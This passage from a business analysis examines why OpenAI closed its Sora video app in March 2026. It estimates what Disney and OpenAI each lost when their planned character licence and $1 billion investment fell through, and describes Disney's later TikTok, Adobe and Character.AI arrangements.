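OpenAI was also preparing to go public. Jin and Toonkel reported that executives looked at Sora more critically as the company tightened its spending before the listing. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially filed to list its shares, but this does not show how much the plan influenced the decision in March to close Sora. Sora reportedly lost about $365 million a year, while OpenAI as a whole was losing billions, so closing Sora would have reduced the company's losses only modestly. Investors may have cared more about whether OpenAI could sell coding tools to businesses.

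Axios suggested that OpenAI also wanted to remove a legal risk before the listing, because Sora had led to complaints about copyright and about fake videos of public figures. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI plot twist*, offered the same explanation as a guess and noted that no other studio had signed a deal like Disney's. The licence would have protected OpenAI from Disney's claims over the licensed characters, but not from claims by other studios or by people whose faces appeared without permission.

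### Whether Disney's characters could have revived Sora

OpenAI closed Sora before it had properly tested whether the Disney licence would attract users, as it was meant to. There was reason to think it might. Altman had said in December that demand for Disney's characters was enormous, and he could presumably tell how often users asked for them. For a year, Sora would also have been the only AI video app allowed to use the characters, which might have mattered more to fans than how its model ranked against others.

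The app's early history offers some support too. Sora was most popular when its feed was full of famous characters, and the number of users fell after OpenAI introduced copyright controls. But the controls came so soon after the launch that their effect is hard to separate from the normal loss of interest in a new app. Downloads also rose in November, a month after Altman promised the controls. The Android launch may have hidden a decline among iPhone users, though, so the rise doesn't rule out that the controls reduced use.

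Even if the controls did drive users away, Disney's characters would have replaced only part of what Sora lost. Many of the early hits used characters Disney did not own, such as SpongeBob and Pikachu, and Disney's brand rules were meant to keep its characters out of the more outrageous scenes. Families might well have liked birthday greetings from Buzz Lightyear, but these are a very different product from the early videos, such as one of SpongeBob fleeing the police.

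More users would also have raised Sora's costs. At Forbes's figure of $1.30 a clip, a million extra free clips a day would have added $1.3 million to daily costs and taken more chips away from coding. The characters could have made Sora profitable only by persuading many more people to pay. Altman's remark was about how much people wanted the characters, not what they would pay for them. OpenAI could have charged extra for Disney videos, but it announced no plan to do so.

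OpenAI's executives knew more about Sora's prospects than anyone outside the company. They could see what users asked for, how many paid and what each clip cost, and they knew that Disney's characters were nearly ready. They could have waited a few months to see how the characters did, but they evidently thought Sora's chips were worth more elsewhere.

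## What Disney lost and what it found elsewhere

Disney lost very little money when the plan collapsed, because it had not bought any OpenAI shares. It missed a paper gain of perhaps $400 million to $500 million on the stake it had planned to buy, and its new chief executive had an embarrassing first week. By November 2026 Disney had found other sources of fan videos, production tools and AI expertise, but none of them let fans generate new scenes with its characters.

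### The money Disney spent

In his May letter, Josh D'Amaro told Disney shareholders that OpenAI had shut Sora and "as a result we will not proceed with our previously planned investment". He added that Disney was still exploring commercial opportunities with OpenAI and other companies, according to TodoTV News (2026).

Disney had no OpenAI shares to write down, but its accounts include $239 million of restructuring and impairment charges that readers could mistake for such a write-down. An impairment is a loss that a company records when something it owns loses much of its value. Disney recorded the charges in the quarter that ended on 28 March, four days after OpenAI announced the closure, and had recorded none in the previous quarter.

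Layoffs are a more likely cause of the restructuring charges than OpenAI. *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* (Lang, 2026) reports that Disney cut jobs in January and about 1,000 more in April. Such charges often consist of severance pay, which a company may record before the employees leave. Disney also had $109 million of these charges in the same quarter of 2025, well before it announced the OpenAI deal.

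Disney did pay lawyers and staff to negotiate the contracts, write the brand rules and prepare for the launch. Its income statement does not list these costs separately, but they were probably tiny by Disney's standards. If 50 people had worked on the project full time from the announcement to the closure, at $300,000 a year each, Disney would have spent about $4 million. Its selling, general and administrative costs for that quarter were $4.1 billion.

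Disney probably didn't lose any cash income from the licence either, since Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI was going to pay entirely in warrants.

Disney instead put the $1 billion towards buying back its own shares, finance chief Hugh Johnston said in August. It also agreed to sell its half of the television company A+E to an affiliate of Hearst for $1.2 billion in cash, according to WDWInfo's *Disney Reports Strong Q3 Earnings* (2026). Together, the two sums roughly match the $2 billion Johnston added to the year's planned buybacks. Disney's shares traded at $108.66 in early May, according to Fox Business' *Disney CEO unveils entertainment giant's new 3-pillar growth plan*. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 0.5% of Disney, whereas in December it would have bought 0.2% of OpenAI.

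### The gain Disney missed on OpenAI's shares

If Disney had completed the purchase, its stake would later have been worth:

value = $1 billion × (later share price ÷ price Disney would have paid)

Without those share prices, outsiders have to estimate Disney's missed gain from OpenAI's total valuation. Disney was to buy at a valuation of $500 billion, according to Bloomberg. Yahoo Finance's *Disney's OpenAI Investment Is Over* (2026) reported that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by April. That is 1.70 times the earlier valuation, which suggests that Disney missed a gain of about $700 million on its planned $1 billion investment.

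That is too high, because a valuation is the share price times the number of shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, so its valuation is $1,000. It then sells 20 new shares at $10 and puts the $200 in the bank. Its valuation is now $1,200, a rise of 20%, but each share is still worth $10 and the original shareholders have gained nothing.

OpenAI sold $110 billion of new shares in its February round, which valued it at $730 billion before the new money. The $852 billion valuation probably includes the money from this round, since it is $122 billion higher, only slightly more than the $110 billion OpenAI had announced. The $730 billion valuation is therefore the better number to use, because it covers only the shares that existed before the round.

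Even using $730 billion may slightly overstate the gain, since OpenAI could have issued other shares over the winter, for example to its staff. For illustration, the last row of the table assumes that these increased the total number of shares by 3%.

| Method | Calculation | Value of Disney's stake | Missed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare total valuations | $1 billion × 852 ÷ 500 | $1.70 billion | $704 million |
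| Leave out the new money | $1 billion × 730 ÷ 500 | $1.46 billion | $460 million |
| Also assume 3% more shares | $1 billion × 730 ÷ 515 | $1.42 billion | $417 million |

All three estimates assume that Disney would have paid the December price. But the two companies had not closed the deal when other investors agreed in February to pay much more. If OpenAI had then insisted on the new price, Disney would not have gained from the increase. The estimates also assume that Disney's shares would have carried the same rights as the later investors' shares.

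The gain would have existed only on paper until Disney could sell its shares, and OpenAI's share price may have changed a lot since April. A fall of about 32% from the February price would have erased the gain. If the warrants' fixed price matched the $500 billion valuation, they could have added $46 million to the gain for every $100 million of shares they covered.

Yahoo Finance wrote that moving on was "probably not a bad thing" for Disney, because OpenAI's rivals were gaining momentum and new investors might have limited room for profit. This is a reasonable argument against investing at a valuation of $852 billion, but Disney had planned to invest at $500 billion.

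### The share price and Disney's reputation

Disney's shares fell in the week of the closure, though reports differ on how far. *Disney CEO's no good, very bad week* (Bove, 2026) reported a drop of more than 4% over the week to Thursday 26 March. *New Disney CEO, Josh D'Amaro, Off to Rough Start* (Bounding Into Comics, 2026) reported an 8% fall, from $100.22 on 23 March to $92.20 later in the week. The second figure exaggerates the change because it compares the week's high with its low, apparently outside normal trading hours.

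The missed gain is far too small to explain either fall. Disney had about 1.74 billion shares, so a gain of $460 million was worth about 26 cents a share. A 4% fall was worth about $4 a share, or $7 billion in total. Investors might also have worried about Disney's plans for Disney+ or D'Amaro's judgement, but they had other bad news to consider.

On the Tuesday OpenAI announced the closure, Epic Games said it was laying off 1,000 people because players were spending less time on *Fortnite*. D'Amaro had been the chief architect of Disney's $1.5 billion investment in Epic, which, unlike the OpenAI plan, had given Disney a stake. A week earlier, Disney's network ABC had cancelled a finished season of *The Bachelorette* after domestic violence allegations against its star. Bove thought the cancellation could cost the company millions.

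A better test would compare Disney's shares with those of other studios in the hours after each announcement. Even that might not separate the effect of the OpenAI news from that of the Epic news, because both came on the same day. The shares had recovered by early May, when Disney reported a good quarter, and were about 8% above their 23 March price.

The harm to Disney's reputation is harder to measure. D'Amaro had just promised a "more connected, personalized, and immersive experience", and Bove argued that the troubles at OpenAI and Epic undermined that promise, even if neither was his fault. 404 Media called the deal a "dalliance with AI garbage" and an utter failure. Bounding Into Comics thought Disney had missed obvious warning signs.

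That last criticism is partly fair. Outside estimates showed Sora's downloads falling in January, yet Bob Iger was still promoting the app to investors in February. Disney was about to invest $1 billion and could presumably have asked OpenAI for better data. But it had no obvious way of knowing how badly OpenAI would want Sora's chips for something else.

Disney's reputation among artists had suffered before the deal collapsed. When the companies announced the deal, Dana Terrace, who created the Disney series *The Owl House*, warned fans on social media that their videos would not belong to them. "They're not paying you to make anything for them, you're paying them," she wrote, according to TheWrap. OpenAI removed the cause of that complaint when it decided to close Sora.

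### Fan videos from TikTok

Disney found a new source of fan videos less than five months after its OpenAI deal collapsed. On 5 August, Disney (2026) announced an agreement with TikTok that lets TikTok creators use material from hundreds of Disney films and series. If they opt in, their videos may also appear on Disney+. The companies planned to pilot the arrangement in the United States "in the coming months" and then expand to other countries. Reuters, in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Disney and TikTok Strike Short-form Video-sharing Deal* (2026), called it the first such agreement between TikTok and a traditional media company.

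The videos are to appear in Verts, a feed of short vertical clips that Disney announced for Disney+ on 12 March, twelve days before the Sora news. Disney had therefore planned the feed without depending on OpenAI. On the February investor call, it had described Sora's videos as one part of a wider move into short and vertical video. When Sora closed, Disney needed another way to generate fan videos, but it still had a feed to show them in.

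Someone editing a clip from a Disney film can cut a lightsaber fight to music, add captions or film a reaction, but the characters still move as Disney's artists and actors made them move. A Sora user would have described a new scene, and the model would have generated a performance that nobody at Disney had seen.

Editing therefore gives fans fewer ways to embarrass Disney, but they can still make a character look cruel by rearranging a scene or replacing the sound. Creators may also be free to use AI tools, since the companies did not mention AI in their announcement.

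Film clips can also show the actors' real faces, which OpenAI's licence excluded. A fan of Luke Skywalker could use footage of Mark Hamill instead of generating a cartoon version of him. Disney's contracts with performers may restrict some uses of old footage, but using a clip doesn't require generating a new performance.

Editing a clip doesn't require a video model, but it takes time and some skill, so fans will make fewer edited clips than AI-generated ones. DoNews argued that this is a good trade for Disney because TikTok's creators already have followers who will watch and share their work. That is plausible, since many Sora videos had hardly any viewers.

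The OpenAI licence included brand rules, so DoNews exaggerated when it also claimed that Disney would have had almost no control over AI videos.

The companies have not published the financial terms. DoNews wrote that Disney was not charging TikTok a licence fee, but it did not give a source. It also noted that neither company had announced a way of sharing revenue with creators. The companies did announce a "Disney Creator Ambassador Program", which offers the best creators unspecified rewards, more visibility, invitations to events and help with their careers. Terrace's complaint about unpaid work for Disney could apply to this deal too, although fans wouldn't be paying for the tool.

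TikTok said its users shared an average of 6.5 million posts about film and television each day in 2025, and that nearly half of the viewers it surveyed had watched a film or show after discovering entertainment content on the app. TikTok has an interest in the survey's result, and some of those viewers might have watched anyway.

Disney's choice of partner was slightly awkward. ByteDance, the Chinese company that built TikTok, also makes Seedance, a video model whose new version horrified many people in Hollywood in February, according to TheWrap. DoNews reported that ByteDance had sold most of TikTok's American business to a group of investors in January. The sale may have made the partnership easier for Disney to accept.

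The TikTok agreement replaces the supply of clips but not the more personal part of the Sora plan. Fans cannot use it to generate a birthday message from Buzz Lightyear, and subscribers cannot make videos inside Disney+, which Iger had hoped they would do. According to Disney, D'Amaro told investors in August that Disney+ would add games, merchandise and more personalisation from spring 2027. Some of these additions may eventually serve the same purpose.

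### Production tools from Adobe

Disney had also lost the business version of Sora, which it had hoped to use for marketing and special effects. Its main announced alternative is a multi-year alliance with Adobe, the maker of Photoshop. The companies had already worked together for decades. Adobe (2026) announced the alliance on 9 November at its annual conference.

Under the agreement, Disney will use Firefly Foundry, Adobe's service for building custom AI models for clients. The models learn from Disney's own material how its characters look, what their surroundings contain and which visual style each franchise uses. Disney's artists can then generate images that match a particular franchise.

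Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs the theme parks, was already using two such models. One turns a hand-drawn sketch into finished concept art of a ride or building. The other generates images in the style of a chosen franchise. Adobe also promised Disney early access to new tools, and engineers and researchers to help use them. The two companies will work together at the film studios' innovation lab and at ESPN.

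This is a safer use of AI than the Sora plan. Disney's employees write the prompts and can discard bad results before the public sees them, so nobody needs a filter to stop strangers from generating videos of Mickey Mouse in a drug deal. The arrangement is also meant to train a model on Disney's material, which Disney had reportedly forbidden OpenAI to do. Disney can more easily accept training when the model is for its own use.

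The description comes mostly from a press release, and Adobe's promise of "commercially safe" results is a sales claim. The agreement is also fairly narrow. Adobe said its technology would support early ideas in the innovation labs and the development of parks and cruises. Both of Imagineering's working models make still images, so they don't yet replace the video effects Disney had hoped to get from Sora.

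Adobe may be paying Disney. The alliance lets Adobe promote its work with Disney's parks, cruise line and ESPN, and increases Adobe's presence on Disney's media platforms. Disney's head of corporate alliances spoke for the company about the deal. These details suggest that the deal is partly a sponsorship, though the companies did not disclose any payments. In December, by contrast, Disney had planned to invest in OpenAI and be its customer.

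Disney could still buy a chatbot for its employees and API access for new Disney+ features, from OpenAI or a competitor. In his May letter, D'Amaro listed workforce productivity and consumer experiences among five areas where he wanted to use AI, but he did not name a supplier for either.

### Expertise from Character.AI

Iger had hoped that the OpenAI stake would help Disney understand AI, but a 0.2% shareholder normally has little access to a company's plans. Disney later sought expertise more directly by hiring Karandeep Anand and most of the staff he had led at the chatbot company Character.AI. Disney had sent that company a legal demand a year earlier.

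Anand became Disney's first company-wide chief technology officer. Cheng (2026) wrote in *Josh D’Amaro Is Dragging Disney Into the AI Era, Kicking and Screaming* that Anand joined in September, but by Lang's dates he officially started on 2 October. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy ten days after that.

Lang, citing a Business Insider report on the bankruptcy filings, wrote that Disney planned to spend about $180 million over three years to pay and keep 66 recruits from a workforce of about 86, or roughly $900,000 per person per year. Disney also offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, together with certain legal claims, subject to the bankruptcy sale. The total is a fifth of the $1 billion Disney had meant to invest in OpenAI, but most of it is for wages and bonuses, whereas the OpenAI investment would have given Disney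 an asset it could later sell.

The hires give Disney engineers who can work on its own products, which shares in OpenAI would not have done. Their experience is in chatbots with personalities, not video. Disney might want them to build talking versions of its characters, but Anand's main task so far is to standardise the AI systems that Disney's different businesses use. According to Cheng, D'Amaro gave him broad powers to do this.

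Cheng reported that many longtime executives resented giving up their own systems, and a person familiar with the company said, "He's made a bunch of enemies." It probably didn't help that Disney had laid off technology workers in September, shortly before it set aside so much money for the newcomers.

Disney's search for a chief technology officer may have been unrelated to Sora. D'Amaro wanted the company to share its data and technology more widely, and he could have hired Anand even if the OpenAI deal had gone ahead. Imagineering could also have used Adobe's image models alongside Sora. The TikTok agreement is the clearest replacement, because it fills the same feed with the same type of fan video that Sora would have provided.

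### Whether Disney was better off

TheWrap argued that Disney was lucky to escape the deal. People close to the company told it that letting the public generate videos had never suited Disney's protectiveness about its characters. Disney's rules for princess merchandise, for example, once barred the princesses from looking at each other.

Some people at Disney also feared that the deal would put off the best directors and writers, who might not want their creations to appear in odd 15-second clips without their approval. Laura Martin, an analyst at Needham, called the collapse helpful for D'Amaro because it "lowers friction with talent" while Hollywood was negotiating with its unions. D'Amaro lacked Iger's relationships with film-makers, so he had more reason to avoid a fight.

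This argument is fairly convincing for March 2026, but the benefit may not have lasted. By November D'Amaro had cut many jobs, including about 150 at Pixar, and was promoting AI tools for the remaining staff. Animators who objected to fans generating their characters could easily object to a model that generates concept art. Disney now describes its use of AI as "human-centered" and "artist-led", which suggests it knows about the problem.

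Disney also kept fuller control of its characters, but only over their licensed use. The end of the OpenAI deal removed one supervised place to make videos of them, and people could still generate them without supervision using Seedance and other video models, which kept improving.

The collapse also freed Disney from the planned year of exclusivity, but this had limited value. If the year had started with the announcement, it would have ended in December 2026 anyway. The exclusivity might not have prevented Disney's agreements with TikTok and Adobe, since neither lets the public generate Disney characters from prompts. The freedom would have mattered more if Disney had quickly licensed its characters to another video generator.

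The strongest reason to think Disney lost something is that it never got to test the licence. TheWrap noted that people had seen the deal as a possible model for media and AI companies working together. In a few months of use, Disney would have learned how often users broke its brand rules, whether fans would pay extra for its characters, and whether the clips brought people to Disney+. It could have used the answers to set a price for the next AI company, or to decide not to license its characters at any price.

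The test would have been risky, since one widely shared video of Elsa doing something obscene could have upset a lot of parents. But Disney had the right to adjust the rules, and the licence would have lasted only three years. Iger compared the deal with putting Disney's shows on iTunes, which let the company see what people bought and at what price. From Sora, Disney got contract drafts, a list of forbidden situations and some experience of working with OpenAI's staff, but no evidence from paying customers.

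## What OpenAI lost

Losing Disney's planned $1 billion investment mattered little to OpenAI, which completed a $122 billion funding round a week after announcing Sora's closure. Disney's characters and public support were harder to replace, but OpenAI needed both less once it had given up video.

### The missing $1 billion

OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that investors had committed $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. As a percentage of that sum, Disney's investment would have been:

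$1 billion ÷ $122 billion ≈ 0.8%

OpenAI was not certain to receive all of the $122 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of it depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The round had grown from the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026).

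| OpenAI's money in early 2026 | Amount | Disney's $1 billion as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| The whole round | $122 billion | 0.8% |
| The round without Amazon's conditional money | $87 billion | 1.1% |
| The amount added after February's announcement | $12 billion | 8% |
| One month's revenue | $2 billion | 50% |

Disney's $1 billion would have been noticeable only among the later investments in OpenAI. Even among these, individuals investing through their banks together put in more than three times as much. OpenAI also had about $4.7 billion in unused bank credit.

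Losing Disney did not lower the price other investors paid, since OpenAI's valuation before the new money was still $730 billion, as in February. This is weak evidence of what they thought about Sora, because most had agreed to invest before it shut down.

OpenAI's other shareholders may even have benefited from the collapse. If OpenAI would have honoured December's price, Disney missed a gain of more than $400 million that would have come at their expense.

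### Disney as a lost customer

Neither company disclosed how much Disney planned to spend on ChatGPT and the API, but its spending on other AI tools gives a rough idea. Disney Food Blog (2026) summarised a Business Insider report on an internal dashboard that tracked about 4,800 product and technology employees at Disney Entertainment and ESPN. Over nine working days in mid-April, they used 3.1 billion tokens (the small chunks of text that AI models process) with Anthropic's Claude and 13.3 billion with the coding tool Cursor. At the rates shown for one employee, that would have cost about $812,000. Over a year of 250 working days, it comes to:

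$812,000 ÷ 9 × 250 ≈ $23 million

OpenAI was earning that much roughly every eight hours. Disney could have spent considerably more by giving ChatGPT to all its employees and building video features for Disney+, but even $240 million a year would have been only 1% of OpenAI's revenue.

OpenAI may have minded more that a competitor was getting Disney's business. Three of the eight employees interviewed for an earlier Business Insider report, *Disney employees detail its internal AI strategy*, thought unapproved tools such as Claude could be better than the ones Disney allowed. At the time, Disney offered its own chatbot, DisneyGPT, along with Microsoft Copilot and an Amazon coding assistant, and expected to add ChatGPT through the OpenAI deal, according to a summary of the report, *Disney employees describe its internal AI strategy*. By April, Disney's dashboard was ranking employees by how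 much they used Claude and Cursor.

Sora's closure probably didn't cause this change. Employees said the dashboard had existed for months, so Disney's programmers had most likely started using both tools before the OpenAI deal collapsed.

There is no good evidence that Disney now buys ChatGPT or API access from OpenAI. People familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel that, despite the December press release, the companies were still only in talks about using ChatGPT across Disney. By 29 March the reporters described the relationship as "effectively dormant". Both companies later said they were still exploring ways to work together, but neither appears to have announced a purchase.

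Disney probably uses some of OpenAI's technology indirectly. Copilot has long relied on OpenAI's models, and Cursor has let programmers choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI. A direct contract is also still possible. Cheng reported that Disney's technology chief, Karandeep Anand, has orders to standardise the AI systems of its businesses. A supplier he chose for all of them could win more work than OpenAI had expected in December.

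### The characters and Disney's endorsement

Most of the character licence, except the rights to still images, became useless to OpenAI when it closed Sora. The notice on OpenAI's old Sora 2 launch page now directs visitors to ChatGPT for still images. With the licence, ChatGPT could have offered authorised images of Mickey Mouse and Yoda, and Google would have had to wait at least a year for similar rights. The loss is hard to price because OpenAI had no published plan to charge extra for those images.

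Disney's endorsement was valuable because the company was suing Midjourney and had accused Google of infringement. Yet Bob Iger told CNBC that OpenAI had agreed to "honor and value and respect" Disney's content, as Fortune reported. Jin and Toonkel considered this backing just as important as the investment, since many people in Hollywood feared that AI companies would exploit their work. OpenAI could point to Disney when it approached other studios. OpenAI needed that help because Sora's weak safeguards had exposed it to lawsuits from media companies, according to VideoWeek (2026).

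Disney did not take back its praise, and its statement in March was friendly. But Iger had based his praise on a licence fee and safeguards that never came into force. OpenAI could no longer cite Disney as a studio it was paying.

The end of the deal may also have left OpenAI with some legal risk. Closing Sora reduced the number of new infringing videos but did not resolve possible claims over old ones. Copyright owners in the United States generally have three years to sue, so Disney could still sue over videos from Sora 2's first weeks. A completed licence might have settled such claims, though the companies never said whether it would. Disney has less reason to sue now that the app is gone, and nobody has reported that it plans to.

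The licence could have hurt OpenAI in court, where other copyright owners could have cited it as evidence of a market for such licences. They can still cite the December announcement, but a deal that never closed is weaker evidence.

### Sora tools for other studios

Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI had hoped to license Sora's business tools to the rest of Hollywood and was weeks from being able to do so when Altman went to Los Angeles in March for *Vanity Fair*'s Oscars party.

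Jin and Toonkel did not name any other studio that had agreed to buy the tools. OpenAI therefore gave up a chance to sell them, perhaps a good one, but it is not known to have given up any signed contracts.

The way Sora ended could make studios more cautious about OpenAI. By late March, Disney was discussing other AI tools with more than a dozen partners. A large film often takes years to make, so a studio that had built its effects work around Sora could have lost the tool during production, even with the six months' notice OpenAI gave API customers. A sensible studio would now ask for a longer commitment or make sure it could switch to another model.

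This worry applies less to OpenAI's main products. OpenAI closed Sora in favor of ChatGPT and its coding tools, so customers of those products had little reason to expect the same treatment. A week after the closure, OpenAI said that businesses provided more than 40% of its revenue and predicted that their share would equal consumers' by the end of 2026. These figures came too early to show whether the closure had deterred customers.

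Tech Brew's *OpenAI gives up on Hollywood dreams* called Sora the first product cut under OpenAI's plan to drop its "side quests". 404 Media's *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* argued that the failure was a bad sign for OpenAI. It also predicted trouble for Paramount's merger with Warner Bros., arguing that the price made sense only if AI made films much cheaper. It claimed that nobody wanted AI "slop" on a service they paid for. That may be true, but the deal collapsed before Disney+ subscribers could see Disney's Sora videos. OpenAI's shortage of chips is also weak evidence of whether AI can cut the cost of a film.

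### The case for closing Sora

OpenAI defended the closure by saying it needed to focus. A spokeswoman told Jin and Toonkel that the company was giving its chips to whatever produced "the most long-term economic value", which she said would help it grow and innovate faster. In a note to employees, Altman praised their willingness to make "difficult trade-offs". According to TheWrap, he later said on the *Mostly Human* podcast that OpenAI needed to concentrate on "automated researchers and companies".

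Some outsiders found the closure of Sora reasonable. Michael Traube, the lawyer quoted by Hughes Hubbard, attributed it to Sora's limited upside and OpenAI's interest in higher-margin work. Tech Brew wrote that it proved the company was serious about coding and business customers, "for better or worse".

OpenAI's own figures partly support the argument. Codex had more than 2 million weekly users at the end of March, five times as many as three months earlier, while Sora had lost roughly half its users since its peak. The figures don't show how much profit OpenAI made per chip from either product, which is what the decision depended on.

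Jin and Toonkel were harsher and wrote that Sora "looks like an expensive strategic miscalculation". Some employees had warned before the launch that a social app designed to hold people's attention would damage the company's brand. The criticism is compatible with OpenAI's defence, because closing Sora could have been right even if launching the app was a mistake. By March OpenAI had already spent the money to develop Sora, and keeping the app open would not have recovered it.

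### The Sora team and Bill Peebles

Altman told employees that the Sora team would move to longer-term projects such as robotics, a field OpenAI had abandoned years earlier. A video model has to predict what happens when a ball hits a backboard or a hand lets go of a cup, and a robot needs similar knowledge to plan its movements. OpenAI had written in its Sora 2 launch post that video models would be critical for training AI that understands the physical world.

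The team soon lost its leader, Bill Peebles, who had created Sora with Tim Brooks, a friend from their doctoral studies at Berkeley. Meta tried to hire Peebles in spring 2025, and OpenAI gave him a raise to keep him, according to people who spoke to Jin and Toonkel. OpenAI then put him in charge of training a new video model and building the Sora app. eWEEK's *Bill Peebles Leaves OpenAI After Sora Shutdown* (2026) reported on 20 April, less than four weeks after the closure announcement, that he was leaving.

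Peebles's departure may have been a bigger loss to OpenAI than Disney's $1 billion. The company could raise money from dozens of investors, but few people knew as much as he did about building a large video model. But OpenAI had less need for that knowledge after March, and Peebles might have left anyway.

In September The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that he was starting a company with Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks, to train its own video models and persuade film-makers to use them. The third founder was Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox who runs an investment firm with Katzenberg. The founders were talking to possible investors, reportedly including Andreessen Horowitz, which had just helped lead OpenAI's funding round.

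### The plan to revive Sora

In October The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to let the new company use Sora. According to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, Peebles's company would adapt the model and sell software or other services based on it to film-makers. OpenAI would receive shares in the company, though the size of its stake is unknown. Neither side had commented publicly.

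The two sides had not settled whether the company would get Sora's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Running a model independently requires its weights, and AI companies usually guard them closely. OpenAI would be taking a smaller risk than usual by handing them over, since Peebles already knew how the model worked and how his team had trained it.

This would let OpenAI profit from Sora without taking computing time from its coding tools, provided the new company ran the model on its own chips. But OpenAI would receive shares in a young private company as payment, so its return would be uncertain, much as Disney's return on its warrants would have been.

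The plan describes professional tools for film-makers. It would not bring back the product Disney had signed up for, because the December deal was mainly about fans making short clips on their phones.

Disney has no role in the reported plan. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a short Chinese news item, mentions Disney only as OpenAI's partner in the cancelled $1 billion deal. Katzenberg ran Disney's film studio until 1994, but he left on bad terms and later sued the company over his pay, so his involvement does not suggest that Disney is involved. To offer Disney's characters, the new company would have to negotiate with Disney, because OpenAI probably never held a finished licence to pass on.
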